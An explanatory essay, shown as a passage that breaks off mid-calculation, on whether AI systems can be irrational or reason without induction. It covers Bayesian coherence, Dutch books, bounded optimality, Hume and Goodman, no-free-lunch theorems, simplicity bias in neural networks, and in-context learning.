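# Could AI systems become irrational or reason without induction?

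## What does it mean to call a machine rational, irrational or neither?

To be rational is to be guided by reasons. A person who takes an umbrella because the sky is dark acts rationally, but one who expects rain, hates getting wet and leaves the umbrella at home for no reason does not. Philosophers, economists and psychologists worked out standards of this kind for humans, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) applied many of them to machines. Could an AI system stop meeting those standards? Could it reason without relying on past experience? How would such a system behave?

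People who raise these questions usually assume that present machines are rational, since they run on logic and arithmetic, and that these machines reason by induction, expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Either assumption could be false while the other is true. Running on logic and arithmetic also does not guarantee rationality, because a chip that always adds correctly can run a program that gives terrible advice.

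People disagree about what "rational" means. MIT SHASS's *The philosophical puzzle of rational artificial intelligence* describes a course that the university first taught in autumn 2025. In the article, a computer science student recalls learning that people act inconsistently with the mathematical rules she had considered a gold standard. She wondered whether it was the humans, the machine learning systems, or mathematics and logic that were irrational.

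### Beliefs and actions

Philosophers distinguish theoretical rationality, which means holding beliefs that fit the evidence and one another, from practical rationality, which means choosing actions that fit one's aims and beliefs. If a delivery robot forecasts rain accurately but drives off with its parcels uncovered, its failure is practical rather than theoretical.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, surveyed how AI, economics, philosophy and psychology use the term "rationality", and found no definition that works for all four. They connect a distinction made by philosophers to the one AI textbooks draw between rational reasoning and rational behaviour. Engineers mostly test behaviour because they can observe it, so a machine can be called rational even when nobody knows much about how it reached its choices.

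Philosophers disagree about what makes a state of mind rational. On one account, rationality is coherence, which means that the beliefs or preferences of an agent (anything that takes in information and acts) are consistent with one another, whatever their content. On a rival account, it is responding correctly to reasons, for example by expecting rain when there are dark clouds. A robot that treats clouds as irrelevant to rain could be rational on the first account, because its beliefs may be perfectly consistent, but irrational on the second, because it ignores good evidence.

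### The formal standards

Most of the mathematics concerns coherence. It starts by replacing all-or-nothing belief with credences, numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how strongly an agent believes something. The usual axioms of probability then require that

- no credence is negative;
- a proposition that must be true gets credence 1;
- if A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B.

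A further rule governs learning. Suppose the robot gives credence 0.3 to clouds followed by rain, 0.2 to clouds without rain, 0.1 to a clear sky followed by rain and 0.4 to a clear sky without rain. Its credence in rain is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Its camera now shows clouds. In the procedure that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes, the robot drops every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero and scales up what remains by a common factor, so that the total is 1 again. Here the clear-sky cases vanish, 0.3 and 0.2 double, and the credence in rain becomes 0.6. Bayes's rule gives the same answer in one line:

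$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{clouds}) = \frac{P(\text{clouds} \mid \text{rain}) \times P(\text{rain})}{P(\text{clouds})} = \frac{0.75 \times 0.4}{0.5} = 0.6$$

The standard for action is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how much it wants that outcome. For each action, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by its credence in that outcome and adds the results, then picks the action with the highest total. Suppose a delivery with the cover on has a utility of 50 in any weather, because the cover slows the robot down, while a delivery without it has a utility of 100 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. Before the camera detected clouds, the expected utility of going uncovered was 0.6 × 100 = 60, so the robot should have left the cover off. Afterwards it is 0.4 × 100 = 40, so the robot should put the cover on.

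The best-known reason for anyone, human or robot, to obey the probability axioms is that breaking them exposes an agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. Suppose a fault leaves the robot with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, which add up to 1.2 instead of 1. If the robot will pay any price up to its credence for a bet that returns 1 if it wins, a bookmaker can sell it a bet on rain and a bet on no rain at 0.60 each. The robot then pays 1.20 and gets back 1 whether or not it rains.

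| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain, bought for 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Bet on no rain, bought for 0.60 | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| Total | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The robot has paid 1.20 for something that returns exactly 1. More generally, a theorem shows that whenever an agent's betting prices violate the axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955. If the prices obey the axioms, no set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss, given some restrictions on the bets allowed.

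Bookmakers can exploit bad learning rules too. A supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also titled *Dutch Book Arguments*, describes an agent that gives credence 0.2 to a proposition T and, supposing T, 0.5 to another proposition S. If it learns T, Bayes's rule requires it to move to 0.5 on S, but it plans to move to 0.6. The bookmaker sells it, for 2 cents, a bet that pays 10 cents if T is true. He also buys from it, for 50 cents, a one-dollar bet on S that counts only if T is true. If T is false, the agent loses 2 cents. If T is true, it gains 8 cents on the first bet, but it now values the bet on S at 60 cents, so the bookmaker sells that bet back to it at that price. The agent loses 10 cents by buying back the bet, whether or not S is true, so it is again down 2 cents overall.

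The argument is not very good as a warning about money. An agent can decline to bet, or it can meet a bookmaker who takes the wrong side of the trade, in which case its bad credences guarantee it a profit (the philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* favours a reading closer to that of Frank Ramsey, who sketched the idea in 1926. Ramsey objected that such an agent's choices would depend on the form in which someone offered it the options. The two rain bets together are a promise of 1, but the robot prices that promise at 1 as a package and at 1.20 as two separate bets. It has this flaw whether or not it ever meets a bookmaker.

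One objection to using the probability axioms as a standard of rationality is that, in their strict form, they require credence 1 in every necessary truth, including every theorem of mathematics. Someone who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved, and is only fairly confident that it is true, breaks this rule but does not seem unreasonable. Full coherence looks like a standard for a reasoner with no limits on its thinking. The objection matters for machines because every actual computer has limits.

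### A chess program on a clock

AI researchers met the same difficulty in engineering. In 1983 Jon Doyle proposed defining AI as the computational study of rational behaviour, which may be one reason people believe that AI systems are rational. But computing the rational choice takes time, and the world changes in the meantime. In response, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Stuart Russell and Subramanian, separated several goals a designer might have. Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook made a version with four goals standard, and a chess program with a fixed time for each move fares differently under each.

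- Perfect rationality means taking, at every instant, the action with the highest expected utility given the information received so far. The program would have to produce the best move the moment its opponent had moved. No program can do that in a game as large as chess.
- Calculative rationality means eventually returning the choice that would have been right at the start of the deliberation. A program that searches every line of play to the end has this property. Russell and Subramanian remark that it may need 10<sup>50</sup> times too long, so it loses on time without ever having picked a bad move.
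- Bounded rationality is the economist Herbert Simon's idea of settling for what is good enough. The program fixes a level in advance, perhaps "keeps me a pawn ahead", and plays the first move it finds that reaches it. It moves in time and overlooks better moves.
- Bounded optimality means running the program that does best on the agent's limited hardware and time. The chess program has it if no other program would score better on that computer with that clock.

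An essay in the online magazine Edge illustrates why calculative rationality is not enough: deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is of little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds. In a 1955 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon proposed replacing the ideal of economic theory with behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. Russell and Subramanian thought this described real decision-makers well, but complained that it gave designers no general instructions.

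Their own list replaces Simon's item with metalevel rationality, in which the agent finds, for each decision, the best combination of a computation and the action that the computation selects. The chess program would examine exactly those lines of play that lead to the best move it could find before the time limit. But working out which lines to examine is also a computation, and often a harder one than choosing the move.

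Bounded optimality avoids this regress because it applies to programs rather than single decisions. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that a finite machine can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must do at least as well as all the others. Bounded optimality therefore always has a solution, unlike perfect rationality. Russell and Subramanian proved that they could construct bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machines, which they illustrated with an automated mail-sorting facility. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi think bounded optimality is the best of the four frameworks, but concede that it is often hard to attain.

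A bounded-optimal chess program may blunder badly in some rare position, because any program that avoided the blunder would use time it needs for other positions. One bad move is therefore poor evidence against the program. A limit on computing can also change which behaviour is rational, not just how closely an agent approaches it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both would gain from cooperating. If they play a known, fixed number of rounds and have unlimited powers of reasoning, betrayal throughout is the only equilibrium. But Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are simple automata, each with a number of internal states that is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

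### Four things that get called irrational

With these standards in hand it is possible to sort out several kinds of failure that everyday speech lumps together.

An honest error is not irrational. The robot that gave rain a credence of 0.4 and left its parcels uncovered chose correctly, even if it then rained, because expected utility depends on the agent's own beliefs. As Russell and Subramanian point out, even perfect rationality therefore does not require omniscience.

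A machine with too little computing power is not perfectly rational, but it can still be boundedly optimal. For example, a chess program that misses a forced win in ten seconds but finds it in ten hours reasons the same way both times.

An incoherent agent is irrational in the strict sense, because it is subject to the standards of reason and fails to meet them. The simplest case is the robot that gives a credence of 0.6 to both rain and no rain. Preferences can also be incoherent. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is open to a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one at a time and that leaves it poorer. Judgement and action can conflict too, as in akrasia, or weakness of will, when an agent acts against its own judgement of what is best. More information would have saved the uncovered parcels, and more time would have revealed the forced win, but neither would by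 itself fix the robot's two credences, because they are inconsistent with each other.

Something is "arational" if the standards of reason don't apply to it. Digestion, the weather and stones are all arational. A thermostat that heats the house in July is malfunctioning rather than reasoning badly.

The line between irrational and arational is the hardest of these to draw, and the formal theory does not help much. Russell and Subramanian define an agent as a physical entity that we wish to view in terms of its perceptions and actions, and they deliberately leave open whether it thinks. A thermostat is an agent in this sense. We can measure how well it performs and compare it with the best thermostat its parts allow, but this does not show that it has beliefs that could fit or fail to fit the evidence. Similarly, a low score on a reasoning test shows that a more impressive machine is irrational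 only given a further argument that it has beliefs and aims. The syllabus of the MIT course includes the question of whether to ascribe beliefs and desires to AI systems.

### Judging a model by a standard it was not trained on

The difficulty is sharpest with language models, the neural networks that engineers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions. A model trained only to predict text might continue "The coin has come up heads five times in a row, so now it is due for" with "tails". This is probably a correct prediction of what people write after those words, even though the completed sentence commits the gambler's fallacy.

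Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi centre their account of language models on a mismatch between what the models are trained to do and how people judge them, which they call the "GenAI Evaluation Paradox". Training rewards a model for predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the model may do this very well. But people read its output as they would another person's speech, checking it for truth and consistency. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that if the model put out only the strings of numbers it uses internally, observers would probably grade it as rational within its limits. They go as far as to hold that hallucinations (fluent statements with no basis in fact) and contradictions may be rational under the model's own objective.

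Other researchers count the same behaviour as a plain failure. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Rationality in Language and Multimodal Agents*, propose four conditions that any rational agent must meet, without claiming that the four are sufficient:

- its decisions rest on facts about the world;
- it does not contradict itself, and it decides alike when the same problem comes in a different form;
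- irrelevant context does not sway it;
- it can rank its options and pick the one it most prefers.

A model that hallucinates breaks the condition about facts, and for Jiang and colleagues that makes it irrational.

Most of this disagreement is about which standard to apply, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi are right that a critic has to name one. But their defence of the models works best for a system trained only to predict. They note that further training for alignment and safety pushes a model towards what people regard as rational, even if its predictions get somewhat worse. If developers have trained a model to give true and consistent answers, it is fair to test it for truth and consistency. The defence could also make almost any system count as rational, since almost any behaviour is optimal for some objective. And a doctor who consults a model wants to know whether to believe its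 answer, which can't be judged from the model's skill at predicting text alone.

An observer who does not know an agent's goal, or misunderstands the game it is playing, will see mistakes where there are none. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report a strict test from Masters and Sardina, under which behaviour is irrational only if it is suboptimal whatever the goal. Few single actions are irrational by that standard. An observer also cannot tell from a poor test score alone whether a system lacks the ability being measured or has it but stumbled over the format.

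### Why acting at random can be rational

Some machines behave strangely by design. Consider a program that plays two slot machines with no information about their odds. The left one pays out 50 per cent of the time and the right one 70 per cent. The program tries each once; the left pays and the right does not. If it now always plays the machine with the better record, it will stay with the left one for ever, because the right one's record is stuck at zero. A standard remedy in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, is to act at random a small part of the time and otherwise take the option with the best record. With one play in ten at random, the program's estimates eventually favour the right machine, and from then on it wins about 69 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6). Each random pull looks foolish by the program's own estimates, but a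 policy that includes them wins more often than always playing the machine with the better record. Random exploration also wastes plays on options the program has already tried many times, and much research goes into reducing this waste.

Another reason to act randomly is that opponents can exploit predictable behavior. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who spots a fixed pattern can beat it, but choosing each option with probability one third loses to nobody on average. Game theorists call such a randomized plan a mixed strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In many games, the Nash equilibria consist of mixed strategies, so an ideally rational player in those games acts partly at random.

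It is less clear whether an agent with unlimited computing power would ever need to randomise outside such contests. Thomas Icard, whose work Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi discuss, accepts that there may be good Bayesian arguments against it, and bases his case for randomising on the resources computation uses and the limits of memory. This fits bounded optimality well, because for a machine with little memory, a coin flip can use fewer resources than a better-informed choice.

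A cautious player can look equally odd. A player who follows the maximin strategy assumes that the opponent will make the most damaging reply and chooses the option that does best against it, often passing up the one with the highest expected payoff. This can be sensible against an opponent who may not be rational, because the equilibrium strategy can then earn less than another strategy. Sam Ganzfried has proposed a compromise between maximin and equilibrium play that depends on the probability that the opponent is rational.

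Such behaviour is rational because it serves a longer-term aim, so an observer who sees only one move usually cannot tell whether it is rational. Not all randomness can be justified this way. A program that is still learning has a reason to explore, and a player facing an opponent has a reason to be unpredictable, but neither reason applies to a machine that gives a user two different answers to the same factual question.

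### Three kinds of inference

The standards so far concern how beliefs fit together and guide action, whereas the assumption that machines reason inductively concerns how they get from one belief to another. Philosophers distinguish three kinds of inference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) illustrates with examples. In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If all ravens are black and this bird is a raven, then this bird is black. In induction, someone reasons from observed cases to unobserved ones, and the conclusion can be false even when the premises are true. For example, they might infer that Louise speaks both Dutch and French because she is a Flemish student and 96 per cent of Flemish students speak both. In abduction, someone infers a hypothesis that would explain the observations. For example, a neighbour might conclude that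 two friends who had fallen out have made up because they are jogging together.

The probability axioms and Bayes's rule do not by themselves make a reasoner inductive. If an agent has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black, whether it should now be more confident that the next one will be black depends on its prior, the probabilities it assigned before it saw any evidence. Its confidence rises with some priors and falls with others, and in either case the agent can follow the axioms and Bayes's rule exactly.

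## Do learning machines reason by induction?

If confidence about the next raven depends on the prior, then anyone who expects it to be black needs a reason to favour a prior that predicts unobserved ravens will resemble observed ones. David Hume looked for such a reason in 1739, though not in terms of priors, and concluded that there was none. His argument applies to machines as well as people because it concerns any inference from observed to unobserved cases.

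### Hume's argument

In Hume's example, people expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because similar-looking bread always has. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs Hume's case against this inference as a series of premises, which can be condensed into five steps.

1. The inference presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones (the "Uniformity Principle").
2. Any argument for this principle must either proceed by pure reasoning, as deduction from self-evident premises does, or draw on experience.
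3. Pure reasoning can establish only claims whose denial is a contradiction. A poisonous loaf tomorrow would be a surprise but not a contradiction, and neither would a change in the course of nature. So pure reasoning cannot establish the principle.
4. An argument from experience would be that the future has resembled the past so far and will therefore go on doing so. But that is itself a step from observed to unobserved cases, so the argument is circular.
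5. There is then no argument for the principle, and without one the expectation about the next loaf has no justification.

An essay in Glass Bead argues that whether pure reasoning can show even that the next loaf will probably nourish depends on what "probably" means. If the probable is whatever has happened more often so far, we still need a reason to think past frequencies will continue. If it is something else, we need a reason to expect the probable outcome rather than the improbable one. David Armstrong and others hold that inferring the best explanation is part of being rational and needs no support from experience. A law of nature might be the best explanation of a long run of nourishing loaves. But a sceptic can ask why the best explanation is a law that also holds tomorrow, rather than one that held only until today.

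Hume thought that no one could stop expecting bread to nourish them. He attributed this expectation to custom, by which someone who has often found flame and heat together expects heat on seeing a flame, without any argument. If he is right, a machine would not need a justification for induction to reason by it.

### Green and grue

Even a proof that the future resembles the past would leave open in which respects it does. Nelson Goodman made this point in the 1950s with an invented colour word. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both fit every observation. But if a miner digs up a new emerald in 2031, the first hypothesis predicts that it will be green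 and the second that it will be blue.

Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to dismiss it. Suppose we define "bleen" like "grue", but with blue and green swapped. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before 2030, and bleen otherwise". *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) draws the general lesson that before any induction we choose the respects in which we expect the future to resemble the past, and that induction cannot certify this choice.

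Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example with numbers. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another. It returned 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. What will it return for 0? Most people would guess 0, because the function that simply returns its input fits all three observations. But so does

$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

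where "mod 19" means keeping only the remainder after division by 19. The added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the function matches the data, but it returns 9 for 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers.

The second function looks rigged, but it belongs to a family of 361 cubics, and the linear functions on these numbers also form a family of 361. Statisticians often advise choosing from a small family of functions, because a large one can fit almost any data by luck, but that advice does not help when the families are the same size. A learner that makes any definite prediction about 0 has to favour some functions over others before it sees the data. Machine learning researchers call this preference its inductive bias.

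### Three bowls of oatmeal

The no-free-lunch theorem extends this point to every possible learner. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and tries to predict whether it will be tasty. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories over three days. Suppose the person has eaten two bowls and has to guess about the third. The table compares three rules for guessing.

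| First two days | Third day | "Same as day two" | "Opposite of day two" | "Always tasty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tasty, tasty | tasty | right | wrong | right |
| tasty, tasty | bad | wrong | right | wrong |
| tasty, bad | tasty | wrong | right | right |
| tasty, bad | bad | right | wrong | wrong |
| bad, tasty | tasty | right | wrong | right |
| bad, tasty | bad | wrong | right | wrong |
| bad, bad | tasty | wrong | right | right |
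| bad, bad | bad | right | wrong | wrong |
| **Times right** | | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

A cleverer rule would not help. Any record of two days has two possible continuations, and whatever the rule predicts matches exactly one of them. More generally, suppose there are n cases with k possible labels each, and a learner has seen m of them. Then k<sup>n−m</sup> labellings fit what it has seen, and k<sup>n−m−1</sup> of those give an unseen case the label it guesses. Its guess is therefore right in a share of

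$$\frac{k^{\,n-m-1}}{k^{\,n-m}} = \frac{1}{k}$$

of them, which is one half for yes/no questions.

The same thing happens if the person predicts all three days, starting with no data. There are 128 possible rules for doing so. Each is right every day in one history, wrong every day in another, wrong once in three histories, and wrong twice in the remaining three.

### What the theorem shows

Counting histories in this way treats all eight as equally likely. An agent with that prior learns nothing from experience. After two tasty bowls, its credence that a third will be tasty is still one half. George Boole noticed the same problem in 1854 with balls drawn from a bag. Critics therefore object that the theorem shows only that all learners do equally well in a world where learning is impossible.

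David Wolpert, who published the first versions of the theorem in the 1990s, describes the equal weighting as a tool for comparing algorithms, not a claim about the world, in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert 2020). He applies it to cross-validation, in which a researcher with several candidate algorithms repeatedly holds back part of the data, checks which candidate predicts it best, and uses that one. If a perverse colleague instead picks the candidate that predicts it worst, the colleague wins as often as the researcher over all possible target functions, once wins are weighted by size. Wolpert concedes that it is hard to construct functions on which the colleague wins. But he thinks that pointing out that real problems are not all equally likely doesn't settle the matter, because the two also do equally well over all possible distributions of problems. To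 justify cross-validation, the researcher needs an assumption about how her candidates relate to the problems she will face, and Wolpert says that nobody has formalised it.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because Wolpert gives no good reason to assign probabilities to possible worlds at all, let alone equal ones. They accept the weaker conclusion that any algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another would do well. But many standard algorithms also take a model as input, meaning a set of hypotheses that the user considers worth trying. Learning theorists can then prove that some ways of choosing from the set are better than others. In this sense, cross-validation is better than the colleague's method.

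This is a good defence of what engineers do, but it does not answer Hume. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that the user's assumptions need justifying, apparently by further inductions that have their own assumptions. The proofs also usually assume that old and new cases are independent draws from the same source, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption. The defence works best for a program with one job, whose user knows something about the subject. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the necessary assumptions become harder to defend as people apply machine learning to more general problems.

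Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the theorem also applies to a machine that tries to learn the right bias from earlier problems, since those problems leave every possible next problem open. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. In an infinite population, each creature computes a fixed function on the numbers from 0 to 18. Each day the creatures are given a number, and only those that return the same number survive. After days with 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those three numbers correctly. But if the population began with every function in equal proportion, only 1 in 19 of the survivors will survive a new number on day four, which is no better than chance. They do better only if simple functions were more common from the start. Ebtekar and colleagues think this is realistic for real evolution, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines.

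### Where a neural network gets its bias

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs match the examples. Nobody explicitly programs in a preference for green over grue, so the source of the network's inductive bias is not obvious.

Sterkenburg and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues that made this a puzzle. The researchers replaced the labels in a standard set of images with random ones. Common networks still learned the training examples almost perfectly, although the random labels contained no pattern that would help with new images. When the labels were genuine, the same networks did well on new images, even though they were evidently flexible enough to memorise anything. Switching off the usual techniques for discouraging over-complicated fits reduced their accuracy only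 slightly.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, looked for the bias in untrained networks. They studied functions that take seven yes/no inputs and give one yes/no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, such functions. They set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones. Here a function is simple if a compression algorithm can greatly shorten the list of its 128 outputs. A list that is all "no" shortens a great deal, while a list without any pattern hardly shortens. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had reported the same tendency in a smaller network.

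Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions fit the 64 training answers exactly. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the test, as the no-free-lunch argument predicts. To test whether the simplicity bias helped the networks, they weakened it by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. These networks still fit the training data perfectly, but they generalised significantly worse when the target function was simple. When the target was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. Averaged over all possible targets, neither would do better than picking at random.

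The weakened bias still made the simplest functions about 10<sup>25</sup> times as likely as the average one, but this was not enough because there are so many complicated functions. Their number grows roughly as 2<sup>K</sup>, where K is the complexity, so a learner avoids them only if its prior falls about as fast, as 2<sup>−K</sup>. In the journal version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (2025), Mingard and colleagues describe the networks' bias as exactly counteracting this growth.

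Training may add to the bias. Developers often penalise large weights, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping weights small amounts to a very strong preference for functions that a short program can compute. The paper acknowledges that a program's length depends on the programming language, and that someone could choose a language to suit any measure of simplicity on finite data. This is the same difficulty Goodman raised, because a speaker of the grue language would find "all emeralds are grue" the simpler hypothesis.

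Sterkenburg and colleagues are more critical. Classical theorems link good generalisation to how inflexible a whole class of hypotheses is, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of the single function a network learns. In their view, the label "Occam's razor", after the maxim that one should prefer simpler explanations, makes a substantial assumption look like an established principle. They consider several ways to fill the gap. One is to suppose that the world is simple, which they find hard to believe as such a general claim. Another is to suppose that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns for a machine to find.

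The experiments by Mingard and colleagues are good evidence that a bias towards simplicity helps with simple targets, though their explanation relies on structure in the data as well as on the bias. But no experiment of this kind can show that future targets will be simple. Trained networks go from observed cases to unobserved ones, so they perform induction in the philosophers' sense, and they have no better ultimate justification for it than people do. It is less clear whether to call this reasoning. It looks more like what Hume called custom, because repeated examples change the network's later outputs without any argument.

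### Examples in the prompt

In language models, induction can also happen after training, when the weights are fixed. If a user types "3 becomes 6, 4 becomes 8, 10 becomes", a capable model will continue with "20". Researchers call this in-context learning. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses the term broadly enough to include learning an unfamiliar language from the prompt.

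Many researchers describe in-context learning as Bayesian updating, and the example shows what that would involve. Suppose that the only candidate rules are "double it" and "add three", with a prior of 0.5 each. Examples can contain typing errors, so each rule produces its own answer with probability 0.9 and, where the two rules disagree, the other rule's answer with probability 0.1. The first example, 3 becoming 6, fits both rules equally well and changes nothing. The second, 4 becoming 8, is nine times as likely under doubling, so the probability of doubling rises to 0.9. To predict what 10 becomes, a Bayesian weighs each rule's prediction by that rule's probability:

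$$P(20) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides a model's error into two parts. One is the gap between the model's predictions and those of an ideal Bayesian predictor. The other is the ideal predictor's own uncertainty about the task, which does not depend on the model and shrinks as the prompt gets longer. The gap may be large, so this division does not show that a model is Bayesian. But earlier work found that simplified versions of the networks behind language models sometimes come close to the ideal on linear problems. *Belief Dynamics* extends the Bayesian account from these simple settings to large models.

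A model could update correctly and still have an unsuitable prior. If the prior for doubling had been 0.2 instead of 0.5, the same two examples would have raised the probability only to about 0.69. A statistician can choose the prior, but *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that in ordinary in-context learning, training sets the balance between prior and evidence, and users can't adjust it directly.

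Shuffling the examples provides another check. Swapping the two examples in the calculation above doesn't change the result, because the probabilities multiply to the same number in either order. A model that gives different answers when the same examples are shuffled is therefore not doing this calculation. The title of *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) suggests a compromise, in which a model's predictions match Bayes's rule on average over many orderings but depart from it in any particular one. That average would be of little help to a user with a single prompt, who sees the prediction for only one ordering.

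*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) used four specially designed games to test whether models do better at induction when they write out their reasoning before answering. Reasoning did not always help, and badly structured reasoning made performance worse by introducing irrelevant or misleading steps. As a hypothetical example, a model given "3 becomes 6" might write "the rule is to add three" and then treat "4 becomes 8" as a typing error. The paper identified three types of failure, which people checked for in the models' written reasoning. Interventions to structure and control the reasoning each improved accuracy. The experiment used models available by May 2025, so it is evidence about how those models reasoned rather than about a general limit on machines.

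### What "non-inductive" could mean

Current learning machines, then, are inductive in training and, at least often, in how they use a prompt. The question of whether a machine could be non-inductive can mean several things.

A machine might use a form of inference other than induction. A chess program that works out the consequences of a move from the rules uses deduction. A diagnostic program that proposes a fault to explain a set of readings uses abduction. Both are ordinary forms of inference. The philosopher Karl Popper denied that anyone reasons by induction.

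The machine might instead reason against induction. The rule "opposite of day two" in the oatmeal table does this by predicting a bad bowl after two tasty ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that such a rule counts as a learning algorithm like any other in the no-free-lunch theorems. It uses past data as much as its inductive counterpart does, and it has an "inductive bias" in the engineers' sense, because it favours some histories over others. As the raven example showed, a counter-inductive agent can also be coherent.

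Finally, the machine might no longer need induction, because it has seen every case or can compute the answer from rules it already knows. A table of all 128 outputs of one of Mingard's functions leaves nothing to predict. Chess comes close to this, since people made the rules and a program can take them as given. It is less clear that a weather simulator does without induction. It computes tomorrow's weather from physical laws and today's measurements, but people learned those laws from observation, and anyone who relies on the forecast assumes that the laws will still hold tomorrow.

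## Could enough simulation replace induction?

A weather simulator depends on laws that people learned by observation, but this may seem to be a weakness only of present machines. Suppose a machine had the exact laws and could compute their consequences arbitrarily fast. It could work out what tomorrow will be like instead of assuming that tomorrow will resemble today. It could also predict things that have never happened. A forecaster who has seen only dry Augusts expects another dry one, but the machine would forecast a flood if the laws and the present state of the atmosphere implied one. Engineers already do this on a small scale when they compute how a bridge will behave under a load it has never carried.

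### Laplace's intelligence and a game with known rules

Pierre-Simon Laplace gave this idea its classic form in 1814. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at a single instant, and that could analyse all this information. It could compute everything in the past and future with certainty. Laplace described this intelligence in an essay on probability to explain why humans, who know so much less, need probabilities.

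Board games come closest to this in practice. In 2017 DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess but no records of human games. The program played 44 million games against itself in about nine hours of training. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, winning 155 and losing 6. It needed no evidence about how chess had gone in the past because it could generate as many games as its training required. Sotala points out in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that chess and Go are formally specified, so an AI system can simulate them perfectly.

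Even AlphaZero still relies on induction. A program that searched every line of play to the end would use only deduction, but chess has far too many lines for that. AlphaZero instead uses a neural network to estimate who is winning. It trains the network on positions from its simulated games, then reasons inductively when it applies the network to new positions.

That step can fail. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, a Go program trained in much the same way. They trained an opponent to exploit it, and this opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the opponent. KataGo had the exact rules of Go throughout, but it misjudged kinds of position that had seldom come up in self-play, and it could not search far enough ahead to detect the errors.

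### Where the premises come from

People can give a chess program its rules because they made them up, but nobody can give a machine the laws of nature in this way. In *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, Beisbart and Norton (2012) argue that a computer simulation is an argument that starts from assumptions about the world and derives their consequences in a very large number of small steps.

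One of their examples is a pendulum. If θ is its angle from the vertical, L its length and g the acceleration due to gravity, then

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = -\frac{g}{L}\sin\theta$$

Suppose the pendulum is one metre long and someone releases it from rest at an angle of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. With g at 9.8 metres per second squared, the equation gives an initial acceleration of −9.8 × sin(0.5), or about −4.70 radians per second squared. The computer pretends that this acceleration stays constant for a hundredth of a second, during which the angle falls to

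$$0.5 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4.70 \times 0.01^2 \approx 0.49977$$

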